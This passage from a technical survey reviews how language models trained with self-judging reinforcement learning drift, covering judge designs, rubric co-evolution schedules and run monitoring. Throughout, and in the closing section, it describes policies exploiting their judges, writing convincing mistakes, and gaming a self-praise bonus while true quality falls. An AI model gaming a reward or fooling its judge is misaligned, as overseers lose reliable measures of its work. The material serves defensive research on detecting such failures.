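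This process replaced the experts in the last two training rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. Its errors are probably more often too lenient than too harsh, because a missed flaw produces a perfect score. If each of 16 independent analyses has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, all of them miss it about 19% of the time. If the judge cannot recognise that kind of flaw, extra analyses do not help, and the judge is then trained on the wrong label.

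Human graders gave the finished model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The experiments tested only the whole system, so they do not show how many expert labels it needed or how well it would have done without them.

Preferences are cheaper to collect than graded proofs and cover more kinds of writing. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, train one model as both policy and judge on a mixture of problems with known answers, ranked answers and open-ended instructions. In the judge's role, the model scores N answers whose correct ranking is known. Its reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

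τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sign[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers, where s is the judge's score and g is the known rank value. A pair in the right order adds 1, a pair in the wrong order subtracts 1, and a tie adds nothing. If A is better than B and B is better than C, scores of 9, 8 and 8 earn two-thirds. Giving all three a 9 earns zero, the same as the average for random scores, so a judge that can rank at all earns more on average by spreading its scores. The size of the gap does not matter, so scores of 5 and 4.9 earn as much as 5 and 1.

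On open-ended instructions, the model's scores for its own answers become the policy's reward, with no outside check. Human preference data can help there only if what the judge learns from it carries over to the policy's newest answers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this data a model may exploit its own reward system. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate reward model. On RewardBench, which tests judges, it scored 85.15 and the separate reward model scored 83.55. RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so a model could score well on it and still be lenient towards the answers its own policy produces late in training. In the team's ablations of the data mixture, a balanced mixture did best.

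### Letting correctness choose the criteria

Known answers can also determine which criteria a judge may use. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called RLCER. One model solves a problem several times and proposes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate frozen model decides which solutions meet each criterion.

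A criterion counts only if some solutions to that problem meet it and others do not, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. The table shows an example with eight solutions, four of them correct.

| Correct solutions that meet the criterion | Wrong solutions that meet it | Correlation | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.26 | Yes |
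| 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 3 | −0.50 | No |
| 4 | 4 | Undefined | No |

The last row matters most for collapse, because a criterion that every solution meets does not count. The policy earns between 0 and 1 for meeting the criteria that count, plus 1 for a correct final answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. When the same model proposes criteria, its reward is based on the share of them that count.

That second reward kept the criteria useful. Without it, the average correlation stayed flat and the policy's reward for meeting criteria rose, because the criteria became easy to satisfy. With it, the correlation rose and the reward became harder to earn. The full method had only a modest effect on accuracy compared with rewarding final answers alone. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% rather than 34.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 33.3% rather than 32.5% on the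 2025 edition. A 4-billion-parameter model did not improve on the 2024 edition.

Sheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the criteria alone, with no reward for the final answer, and its accuracy still rose. With random rewards, accuracy did not improve and dropped suddenly at around 200 steps. This shows that the criteria carried real information, but they were still selected using known answers, so the run was not label-free.

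The correlation test is noisy with few solutions. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct, and each solution has a one-half chance of meeting a criterion whether or not it is correct. The criterion still passes the test about 36% of the time with eight solutions and about 23% of the time with 16. A useless criterion like this won't pass consistently, but it can add noise to the reward on any one problem. If all the solutions to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, no criterion can pass.

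The test can also go wrong if the model checking the criteria guesses whether a solution succeeded and the guess influences its verdict. The correlation then reflects the guess rather than the criterion. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which uses criteria to assess agents, guards against this with a prompt that tells the judge to ignore whether the run succeeded and to quote the exact action that broke a criterion.

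### Letting a program choose the tasks

In some loops the model also writes the problems, and bad problems can undermine an otherwise good reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of checking tasks and checking answers. A 4-billion-parameter model acted as both proposer, writing a Python program and an input, and solver, predicting the output. A gate admitted a task only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

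The solver's reward depended either on the true output (grounded) or on the share of its 16 answers that matched (agreement). The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, which the team measured by comparing the solver's answers with either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single integer.

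| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
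| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, every version learned, including the one that never compared the solver's answers with the truth. Without the gate, every Python run collapsed. The runs with agreement rewards ended with nearly unanimous wrong answers. The runs with grounded rewards failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how decimals were displayed, which made the true output unpredictable.

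Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate. In the small language, however, solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy even with the gate off. Grounded rewards were therefore enough to prevent collapse, though not to produce much learning, where every task had one definite output.

Their other claim, that a strict gate is enough whatever the reward, is also too broad for other loops. Shafayat and colleagues trained on competition problems with definite answers, and majority voting still collapsed. The gate itself also provides grounding, since it runs every program. The safest reading is that when a loop generates its own tasks, both the tasks and the answers should be checked wherever possible.

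Grounding only the proposer may do harm. In Python, with the gate off and an agreement reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and suggest that clean tasks made it easier for the solver to agree with itself. The evidence for a general effect is thin, because in the small language the run with the grounded proposer finished higher than the run without it, at 0.38 against 0.18.

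The team then trained with agreement rewards while letting some invalid tasks through the gate. Accuracy hardly changed when the gate admitted 5% of them, but it fell from 0.651 to 0.004 as the share admitted rose from 20% to 40%. In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid tasks. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict. Oddly, admitting 5% did much more damage when it began late than when it began at the start, though variation between runs may explain part of the difference. The strict gate had the best result in both experiments, but with it, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool late in training, and progress stalled.

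### An answer the judge works out for itself

When the correct answer isn't known, the judge can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the policy's. Telling it to do this before giving a verdict is not enough. After the self-judging loop had taught the policy to write convincing mistakes, Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The commit-first procedure changes the order of the steps so that the judge commits to an answer first.

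1. The judge receives the question and the policy's answer.
2. Before making any comparison, it writes its own final answer after the words "My answer:".
3. It compares the two final answers and accepts only if they match.

On the same 128 test questions, this reduced the false acceptance rate from 0.719 to 0.012. The judge's committed answer was correct 97% of the time, even though the policy's answer was in view. A Llama judge also improved, with discrimination rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

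Blind solving hides the policy's answer until the judge has solved the question itself. Across all 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, so its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was 0.96.

#### Why the judge's error rate is a cap

Let C be the policy's answer, S the judge's own answer and T the true answer. The judge accepts only when S = C. If C is wrong and the judge accepts it, then S equals a wrong answer, so S is wrong too. Every false acceptance therefore requires an error by the judge:

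P(S = C, given C ≠ T) ≤ P(S ≠ T, given C ≠ T)

The right-hand side is the judge's error rate on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the questions, which gives a cap of about 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because the judge also has to make the same mistake as the policy.

The inequality holds even if the policy's answer influences the judge, but the judge's error rate may then be much higher than when it solves blind. Independence lets someone measure the judge's accuracy before training and rely on the cap during training. The judge with the recompute prompt accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719, far above 0.07, so it cannot have been solving independently and accepting only matches.

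The cap limits false acceptances but not false rejections. The judge rejects a correct answer whenever its own answer is wrong, so a policy gets no credit for solving a problem the judge cannot. This could prevent the kind of result Simonds and colleagues reported, in which a policy outperformed its judge.

#### Using blind solutions as the reward

Zhou repeated the training loop with the blind-solve verdict as the reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge, the share of wrong answers accepted had risen from 65% to 89%. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, false acceptances stayed at around 0.5% in all three runs, two of which used seeds from runs that had inflated under the ordinary reward.

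The policy's accuracy did not improve in either experiment. The reward prevented the judge's scores from inflating, but two short training rounds were too few to teach much mathematics, even when true correctness was the reward.

These tests were unusually favourable to the judge, which could solve far more of the questions than the policy did. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the blind solver had 2,048 with reasoning enabled, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from independence.

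In many self-training loops, the judge and policy are the same model with the same time to reason. The judge's blind solution is then just another sample from the policy, and rewarding a match rewards agreement between two samples. The cap still holds, but it rises as the model gets worse. If the model drifts towards giving one answer to every problem, the judge's answer drifts too, so the two still match. A separate solver, or a frozen copy with more time to reason, would avoid this particular feedback.

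#### When the judge cannot solve the task

Committing first can make a weak judge worse. In Zhou's coding test, the judge picked one of 16 programs for each problem. Making a 1.7-billion-parameter judge sketch its own solution first raised the judge-truth gap from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of its solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing the programs with a bad reference. When it had to write a complete program instead, the gap rose to 0.664. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227, and the gap for a 14-billion-parameter judge was about the same, at 0.225.

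Even the capable judges still had a substantial gap, partly because two correct programs can look entirely different. The judge has to decide whether a program is equivalent to its own solution, so the proof of the cap, which relies on exact matching, no longer applies. Where tests exist, running the programs on them is much better.

Before using this method, an operator should measure how often the judge solves a sample of training problems with known answers, especially those the policy gets wrong. The judge's average accuracy can be high because it solves the easy problems, even if it fails on the same hard ones as the policy.

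### Open-ended writing

Essays and advice have no final answer to match, so neither the cap on false acceptances nor RLCER's correlation test carries over to them. Sheng and colleagues have not tried the test on tasks without checkable answers. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric before it sees the answer, but leaves this for later work. This would stop the judge from choosing criteria that suit the answer, but it would still decide whether the answer meets them, and a convincing answer could still mislead it.

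Developers can tie the judge's reasons, as well as its verdicts, to evidence outside the loop. In *EnGRICH* (2026), one model lists up to five points that a good comparison of two answers should address. A frozen model then checks the judge's critique against the list, with the judge's final choice removed so that a correct choice cannot make up for a poor critique. But the model that writes the list has no access to human critiques or preferences. If the list omits the decisive point, a critique that also omits it can still score well.

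Deliberately flawed answers provide another partial check on the judge. *Reward Engine* (2026), which builds rewards for agents with open-ended tasks, tests each reward against counterexamples before use. A repaired reward must pass the earlier cases as well as the new one, and it stays frozen while in use. For writing, an editor could delete a necessary section or insert an invented quotation, and the judge should then prefer the original. Such pairs are easy to make, and we know which answer is better, but they test only for faults that someone has thought of, and the policy may find others.

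Programs can check some parts of a text, such as its length or whether a quotation appears in the cited source, but not whether an argument is persuasive or a story is good. Human preferences are still the most direct way to tie the judge to overall quality, provided that people keep comparing the policy's recent answers so that the judge doesn't become outdated.

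## Deciding when to update the judge

Even a judge with good training data needs an update schedule. A frozen judge becomes outdated as the policy changes, but a judge can drift with the policy if it updates just as fast. Developers have tried four schedules.

- Freeze the judge for the whole run.
- Update it at every step, together with the policy.
- Alternate between policy and judge in phases of fixed length.
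- Switch away from the policy only when its scores lose their spread.

*Cooper* showed that updating the judge at every step can work when a rule-based checker selects the training pairs. Choosing a schedule is harder without such a checker, because each update may make the judge worse.

### A world small enough to check every output

Sarr compared several schedules in his toy world of 4,096 possible outputs, each with a known true quality. Both the policy and the judge are small recurrent networks, and Sarr pretrained the judge to agree only partly with true quality. The judge's alignment is the rank correlation between its scores and true quality.

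In the baseline, the judge updated after every policy update. Sarr ran it with five random seeds. True quality jumped in the first round and then barely changed, while the judge's scores for the policy's outputs rose throughout. Most runs levelled off at about the same quality, but one stayed much lower.

| Judge | Mean true quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
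| Never updated | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with correction on true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Reset towards its starting weights at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Continuously corrected towards true quality (oracle) | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Freezing the judge made almost no difference to quality, but updating it once per ten policy updates closed about half the gap between the baseline and the oracle. Sarr attributes this gain to the slower judge drifting less and giving the policy more time to explore before it settled on a few outputs.

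Alignment alone cannot explain the result, since the frozen judge had higher alignment but a worse policy. One possible reason is that alignment counts every output equally, including the many that the policy never produces. Occasional updates may improve the judge on the outputs the policy is currently producing while making it slightly worse on others. We cannot confirm this from Sarr's averages.

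The size of the gain is also uncertain. Sarr tried updating the judge every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates and reported only the best setting, which was 10. An even longer interval might have done better, although 10 was also the best in the runs with label correction, where he also tried 200.

One bad seed also lowered the baseline's score. Sarr found that averaging several judges removed this outlier without raising the level the other runs reached. If those runs ended near the ensemble's 1.747, the bad one ended near 0.98, and avoiding such a run accounts for about half of the improvement from slower updates.

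The label correction periodically trained the judge on a small sample of outputs with their true quality. Sarr calls this a toy version of meta-rewarding, but it is a form of grounding, because the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had no true labels. Combining the correction with slower updates raised quality by only 0.065 over slower updates alone, which is a small difference given that there were five seeds and the setting was chosen as the best of several.

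A toy experiment without language gives a reason to test updating the judge less often, but the best interval for a language model could be very different from ten.

### Taking turns with a reward model

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* tests alternation on language models, with a judge whose weights change. The policy and the judge, a reward model, each have 8 billion parameters. The team split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, one for each step.

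1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO updates the policy.
2. The policies from before and after this update both answer new prompts. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs, with the newer answer labelled as better. The team mixes in pairs ranked by the original reward model to keep it from forgetting what it knew.
3. The policy trains again, using the updated reward model.

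The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first policy update and to 54.1% after the second. Three rounds of DPO with the original reward model reached 47.2%, using all the prompts for the policy.

The new reward model cannot explain that whole difference, because Mutual-Taught already led by 38.4% to 33.6% after one policy update, before the reward model changed. The two methods used different learning rates, which may explain part of this early lead.

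A cleaner test used successive versions of the reward model to train a different policy, Mistral 7B, for one round. The win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. The updates therefore made the reward model more useful, even for a policy whose answers it had not trained on.

The team added two guards in case the policy gets worse during an update. It compares saved versions of the new policy with the old policy on 2,000 prompts, keeps the best one, and stops if that version wins less than 60% of the comparisons. It also drops training pairs in which the newer answer scores lower than the older one by more than one standard deviation of the older answers' scores.

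Both guards use the reward model that has just trained the policy, so they catch a decline only if that model can detect it. If the policy has learned to exploit the model, the newer answers score higher, pass both checks, and enter the next reward model's training data as the better answers.

Each new reward model starts from the original weights, so errors do not build up in the weights, though they can still carry over through the training pairs. A second full round brought further gains, but the team also restarted the policy from its original weights for that round. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-separated judge updates can help, but not that a long continuous run would stay stable. The team warns that unlimited iteration may lead to over-optimisation.

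### Changing the rubrics but not the judge

*EVOLM* changes its rubrics but keeps its judge frozen, as does RACE, discussed below. Both provide evidence about when to refresh criteria, but not about when to update a judge's weights. If the frozen judge misreads a criterion or accepts confident nonsense, new rubrics may work around the weakness but cannot remove it.

Li and colleagues alternated between training the policy and training the rubric generator, in phases of equal length. They tried five phase lengths and measured the policy's average score on twelve benchmarks and how well the rubrics helped the judge choose the better answer on RewardBench 2, a fixed test set.

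| Steps per phase | Policy average | Rubrics on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 68.5 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 68.6 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

Phases of 50 steps gave the best policy. Li and colleagues argue that very short phases give neither role enough time to learn, while long ones train the rubric generator on outdated answers. This is plausible, but scores across the phase lengths differed by at most 1.4 points. Changing the frozen judge's size produced larger and less orderly differences, with averages of 69.3 for 1.7 billion parameters, 66.5 for 4 billion and 69.0 for 14 billion. If differences between runs can be that irregular, the advantage of 50 steps over 20 or 100 may be due to chance.

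Alternating also gains less over sequential training when both get their answer pairs from the same source. Li and colleagues compared *EVOLM*, which alternates, with sequential training, which trains the rubric generator first and then freezes it while the policy learns. The alternating version scored 69.3 and the best sequential version 68.3, but their answer pairs came from different sources. With the same source, alternating scored 68.6 against 68.0 in one comparison and 68.6 against 68.3 in the other.

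A policy's average score is an imprecise measure of rubric quality. In one variant, only 23% of the rubrics were still in a valid format by step 1,000, but the policy averaged 69.5, the highest in the ablations. Adding a reward for correct format kept 99% of the rubrics valid, and the policy averaged 69.3.

One frozen judge, a conventional reward model that gives a single score without a rubric, did much worse. It reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced a policy that averaged only 59.7, so high accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not make it a good judge to train against. Rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B generator gave a policy average of 67.5 with the same frozen 1.7B judge, so being frozen does not fully explain the poor result.

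The phases also don't fully separate the two roles. By default, both roles share one model, so each policy update changes the rubric generator too. Using a separate model for each role raised rubric accuracy from 46.0 to 48.4, but the policy average stayed at 69.3.

#### Updating rubrics at every step

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both answers and rubrics, with each update covering both tasks. For each question, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and writes four sets of new criteria. It earns reward for criteria that separate the current answers and for agreement between the sets. Rewarding agreement carries the risk, described earlier, of coordinating on the wrong feature.

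Updating this fast could easily cause drift, but much of the system stays fixed. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are wrong, redundant or unsupported by the question. A separate frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the answers. The original criteria count towards every answer's reward, however many new ones appear. The method retires a newer criterion once every answer satisfies it.

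Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.28, compared with 52.90 when trained on fixed rubrics. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were 61.13 and 59.05. All four figures are means over three seeds, and a model from a different family than the ones used in training did the scoring.

Guan and colleagues also tested fresh rubrics from a separate model that received no training. Those runs averaged 53.19 and 59.07, barely better than fixed rubrics, so refreshing the criteria was not enough by itself. Removing only the rubric-writing update from the full system lowered its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by 3.55 points, which suggests that learning to write better criteria mattered. These comparisons show that frequent updates can work with enough fixed checks, but they do not compare frequent updates with slower ones.

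### When later answers are not better

Mutual-Taught and *EVOLM* both depend on newer answers being better than older ones, which in *EVOLM* come from 20 to 100 steps earlier.

The effect of a declining policy follows from the rubric generator's reward, which rises with the newer answer's lead in score. Suppose the newer answer is truly better in a share p of the pairs, and a good rubric always scores the better answer m points higher. Its average reward is then

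pm − (1 − p)m = (2p − 1)m

If the newer answer is better 60% of the time, the good rubric earns 0.2m. At 50% it earns nothing, and at 40% it loses 0.2m. Below 50%, training would favour rubrics that score worse answers higher. The next policy phase would produce more of those answers, so the newer answers in the next set of pairs would be worse still, but the method would again label them as better.

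A rubric can also go wrong while the policy is still improving slowly. Suppose the newer answer is better in 55% of pairs and longer in 90%. A rubric that scores the better answer 0.4 higher earns an average reward of 0.04, while one that scores the longer answer 0.1 higher earns 0.08. The length rubric earns twice as much because length changes more consistently than quality. Scores within each rollout group may stay well spread, so a check for zero-variance groups would not reveal the problem.

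Slow improvement may be common. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced *EVOLM*'s fixed alternation, and the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000. The benchmarks may have missed improvements in open-ended writing, but answers written 20 to 100 steps apart in that part of the run probably differed little in the abilities the benchmarks did measure. The order in which the policy wrote them was therefore weak evidence of which was better.

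Li and colleagues tried gaps of 5 to 20, 20 to 100 and 100 to 300 steps, and the policy averages ranged from 68.6 to 69.3. The size of the gap therefore made little difference in runs that went well, but the results don't cover runs in which the policy declines.

They also tried two sources of pairs that do not depend on the policy improving. In one, the model guesses which question an answer was meant for and then answers the guessed question. The original answer should fit the real question better than the new one does. In the other, the model answers a question with and without a rubric in view, and the answer written with the rubric is labeled as better. Each source gave a policy average of 68.6, only 0.7 points lower than with pairs that assume the policy improves. Both have limits, since guessed questions mainly test relevance and the rubric comparison relies on the current rubric already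 being good.

An operator can easily check the assumption before a rubric phase by taking pairs from the planned training data and using people or known answers to decide which answer in each pair is better. If the newer answer wins 60 of 100 clear comparisons, its win rate is about two standard errors above chance. If it wins only about half, there is no good reason to train on those labels. The policy's own judge should not make this comparison, because a judge that the policy has exploited will prefer the newer answers.

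### Switching when the scores lose their spread

A fixed schedule keeps training the policy until the phase ends, even if the scores have stopped distinguishing answers. In their reproduction of *EVOLM*, Chen and colleagues used 100 fixed prompts to measure the share of rollout groups with zero score variance. It was between 27% and 32% at the checkpoints from step 200 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000.

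With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the late rise is only suggestive. Li and colleagues also reported that 99% of their rubrics stayed valid, but in the reproduction the share was 70% at step 200, 99% at step 600 and 82% at step 1,000. So some of the late loss of spread may come from badly formed rubrics.

*EVOLM* discards zero-variance groups and samples more prompts until it has 64 useful ones. When 27% of groups have zero variance, it needs about 88 prompts to fill a batch, and at 44% it needs about 114. As the share rises, batches stay full, but each one requires more sampling and contains a more heavily filtered set of prompts.

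Chen and colleagues propose RACE, a schedule that uses the scores to decide when to switch. Like *EVOLM*, it uses one Qwen3-8B model to write both answers and rubrics, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B model as the judge.

1. After each policy step, count the groups whose mean score is high and whose standard deviation is at most 0.06.
2. Average the share of such groups over time, giving recent steps more weight.
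3. When this average reaches 40%, pause the policy and train the rubric generator.
4. Compare the generator's average reward over the last five steps with the five before. Return to the policy when the improvement is 0.005 or less.

The averaging prevents one unusual batch from causing a switch. If the newest step has a weight of 0.1 and half of all groups are saturated from the start of the phase, the switch comes after 16 steps. If 60% are saturated, it comes after 11. If the share stays below 40%, the policy phase continues.

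RACE also adjusts its thresholds during training, with targets of about 25 steps for policy phases and about 12 for rubric phases. If policy phases become shorter than that, it raises the 40% threshold, so a run that saturates faster has to reach a higher level of saturation before it switches. This partly defeats the purpose of the trigger. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second.

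#### What the rubric phase rewards

RACE trains the rubric generator on pairs from groups in which the answers varied but the scores failed to separate them. For each pair, it keeps the order given by the old rubric. A new rubric's reward is

new score difference / max(old score difference, 0.05)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the old rubric scored two answers 0.90 and 0.80, a new rubric that scores them 0.95 and 0.55 earns the maximum of 1. A rubric that merely reproduces the old difference of 0.10 also earns 1. The reward thus encourages rubrics to separate the pair reliably, but not to widen the gap beyond its old size unless that gap was below 0.05.

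This avoids *EVOLM*'s assumption that newer answers are better, but it relies on the ranking from a rubric that has just failed to tell most of the group's answers apart. If that ranking came from noise, the generator learns to reproduce the noise. When the old scores tied exactly, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better, so the label carries no information about quality.

Chen and colleagues report that about 5% of the pairs in a sample from rubric training were near-ties. This is surprisingly low, because 24.5% of the policy's rollout groups had no spread, and every pair from such a group is a tie. RACE leaves out groups whose answers are too alike, which may explain some of the difference.

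#### Results and ablations

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for *EVOLM*, and it scored higher on all eight. More than half of the total gain came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. RACE's rubrics also scored higher on RewardBench 2, at 49.2 compared with 46.0.

It achieved this with about 200 rubric updates instead of 500. Each update reuses old answers but still requires 512 new rubrics and 1,024 judge calls, so making fewer updates saves substantial computation. The comparison with other methods is weaker than it appears because Chen and colleagues ran only RACE themselves, three times, and used published scores for the rest.

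The ablations test the parts of the method separately.

| Version | Policy average | Rubrics on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds that do not move | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps, with group filtering | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Rubric training on uniformly sampled data | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Policy updates from all groups | 70.8 | 48.7 |

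Replacing the trigger with random or fixed phases lowered the policy average by about 1.6 points and caused the largest losses in rubric quality. This suggests that the trigger helps, but the fixed version also spent far more steps on rubrics than RACE did. A fairer control would use fixed phases of 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps, which are RACE's target lengths. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the trigger's benefit a better fixed schedule would also provide.

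The method was also sensitive to its target phase lengths. With targets of 10 policy steps and 5 rubric steps, the average fell to 71.4, no better than random phases. This may be partly because comparing two five-step windows takes at least ten steps, so a rubric phase cannot meet a target of five. An operator adopting RACE would still need to tune the schedule.

Over the whole RACE run, Chen and colleagues found that 24.5% of groups had zero variance, with no sustained rise. This is lower than the 27% to 44% in their reproduction of *EVOLM*, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the RACE figure comes from the prompts used in training and the *EVOLM* figure from the 100 fixed prompts.

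RACE's trigger does not distinguish between causes of saturation. If a policy answers nearly every question correctly, RACE still switches to rubric training and rewards the generator for separating answers that may be equally good. Operators therefore need to find the cause of saturation before changing the rubrics.

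## Monitoring a run and finding the cause of uniform scores

An operator can tell from the scores alone that they are uniformly high, but not whether the policy has mastered its prompts or the judge has stopped telling answers apart. To find out which, the operator needs true answers for a sample of prompts, along with copies of the early judge and the early answers saved before anything looks wrong.

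### What to log

| Measure | How to compute it | Needs true answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Score histogram | Count each raw score and record the share at the commonest value | No |
| Spread within groups | Take the standard deviation of each rollout group; record the average and the share of groups at zero | No |
| Tie rate | Count the pairs within a group whose scores differ by less than a small tolerance, and divide by all pairs | No |
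| High-and-flat share | Count the groups with a high mean score and a standard deviation below a cutoff | No |
| Variety | Compare the wording and the final answers within each group | No |
| Judge noise | Score the same answers several times | No |
| Discrimination and judge-truth gap | Compare the judge's verdicts with the hidden anchor | Yes |

The histogram should use raw scores, before a threshold turns them into verdicts. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that different score distributions can produce identical verdicts. If a judge accepts anything above 0.5, accepted answers that once scored between 0.6 and 1.0 could all start scoring exactly 1.0 without changing the acceptance rate.

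*Correct Is Not Enough* reports that a Qwen2.5-7B judge, prompted directly with a rubric, gave the top score to 573 of 600 answers sampled during training, with a mean score of 0.990. If those scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight answers would have identical scores. The real share would probably be higher, since answers to the same prompt tend to have similar quality.

Across a whole dataset, the tie rate tells you little beyond the share of scores at the most common value. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of replacing a judge with a new version, describes a Mistral judge that gave 93% of its scores the same value and tied 86% of pairs. The clustering alone would produce about that many ties, since 0.93² is about 0.86. The tie rate is more useful within rollout groups, because the policy learns only from score differences inside a group.

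A single measure of spread can miss a gradual decline. He and colleagues define the collapse rate as the share of groups whose scores have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically 0.000001, so it catches only exact ties. In the RACE run by Chen and colleagues, the share of exact ties was 24.2% around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700, which suggests no problem. But the average standard deviation fell from 0.073 to 0.064 over the same period.

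The high-and-flat share distinguishes groups in which every answer scores high from those in which every answer scores low. In the RACE run, every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the zero-variance groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rubrics could no longer separate answers. But they did not check these groups against true answers, so some may have contained eight good answers.

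#### Measuring variety

Chen and colleagues measure variety in two ways. The first divides the number of distinct trigrams (sequences of three tokens) in a group by the total number of trigrams. The second uses a frozen model to turn each answer into a vector, then averages 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

Both methods can mislead when correctness depends on a few tokens. Two solutions that differ only in the final number look almost identical, even if only one is right. When the voting loop collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, so its trigram variety would have been high. For problems with short answers, it therefore helps to also count the distinct final answers, both within groups and across prompts.

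#### Separating real differences from noise

The spread of scores within a group comes from both real differences between answers and random variation in the judge's scoring. *Thomson* (2026) separates the two by having the same judge score every answer several times. If the scores in a group have a variance of 0.0036, and repeated scores of a single answer have a variance of 0.0027, real differences account for 0.0009, or a quarter of the total.

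This check doesn't need to run at every step, since a few dozen groups per audit give a reasonable estimate. But it can't show whether real differences in score reflect quality. A judge that consistently prefers longer answers would pass easily, so *Thomson* still uses expert preferences to decide whether a reward is valid.

#### Two sets of labelled answers

An audit needs two sets of answers with known correctness. The first set stays fixed, and the current judge rescores it at each audit. If the scores change, the judge has changed.

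A fixed set cannot detect the judge's failures on the policy's newest answers. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that results on a fixed set depend only on the judge and the stored answers, so they show that the judge is stable but not that it is right about new output. The second set therefore consists of fresh answers from the current policy to questions with known solutions. Zhou built the hidden anchor this way, with audit questions that never appeared in training.

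Discrimination and the judge-truth gap are measured on the fresh set. The acceptance threshold should stay the same throughout the run, and the log should also include the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Thresholds do not carry over between judges. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge and environment, at a false-positive rate of 5%, because judges use different parts of the 0–10 scale.

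### Why reward and loss can look healthy

Mean reward is the average of the judge's scores, so it rises both when the answers improve and when the policy learns to exploit the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a planted feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. Typically, the total reward kept climbing while the plain rubric score stalled or fell.

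A policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 when it trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus, and the total reward would not have shown the drop. Training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4.

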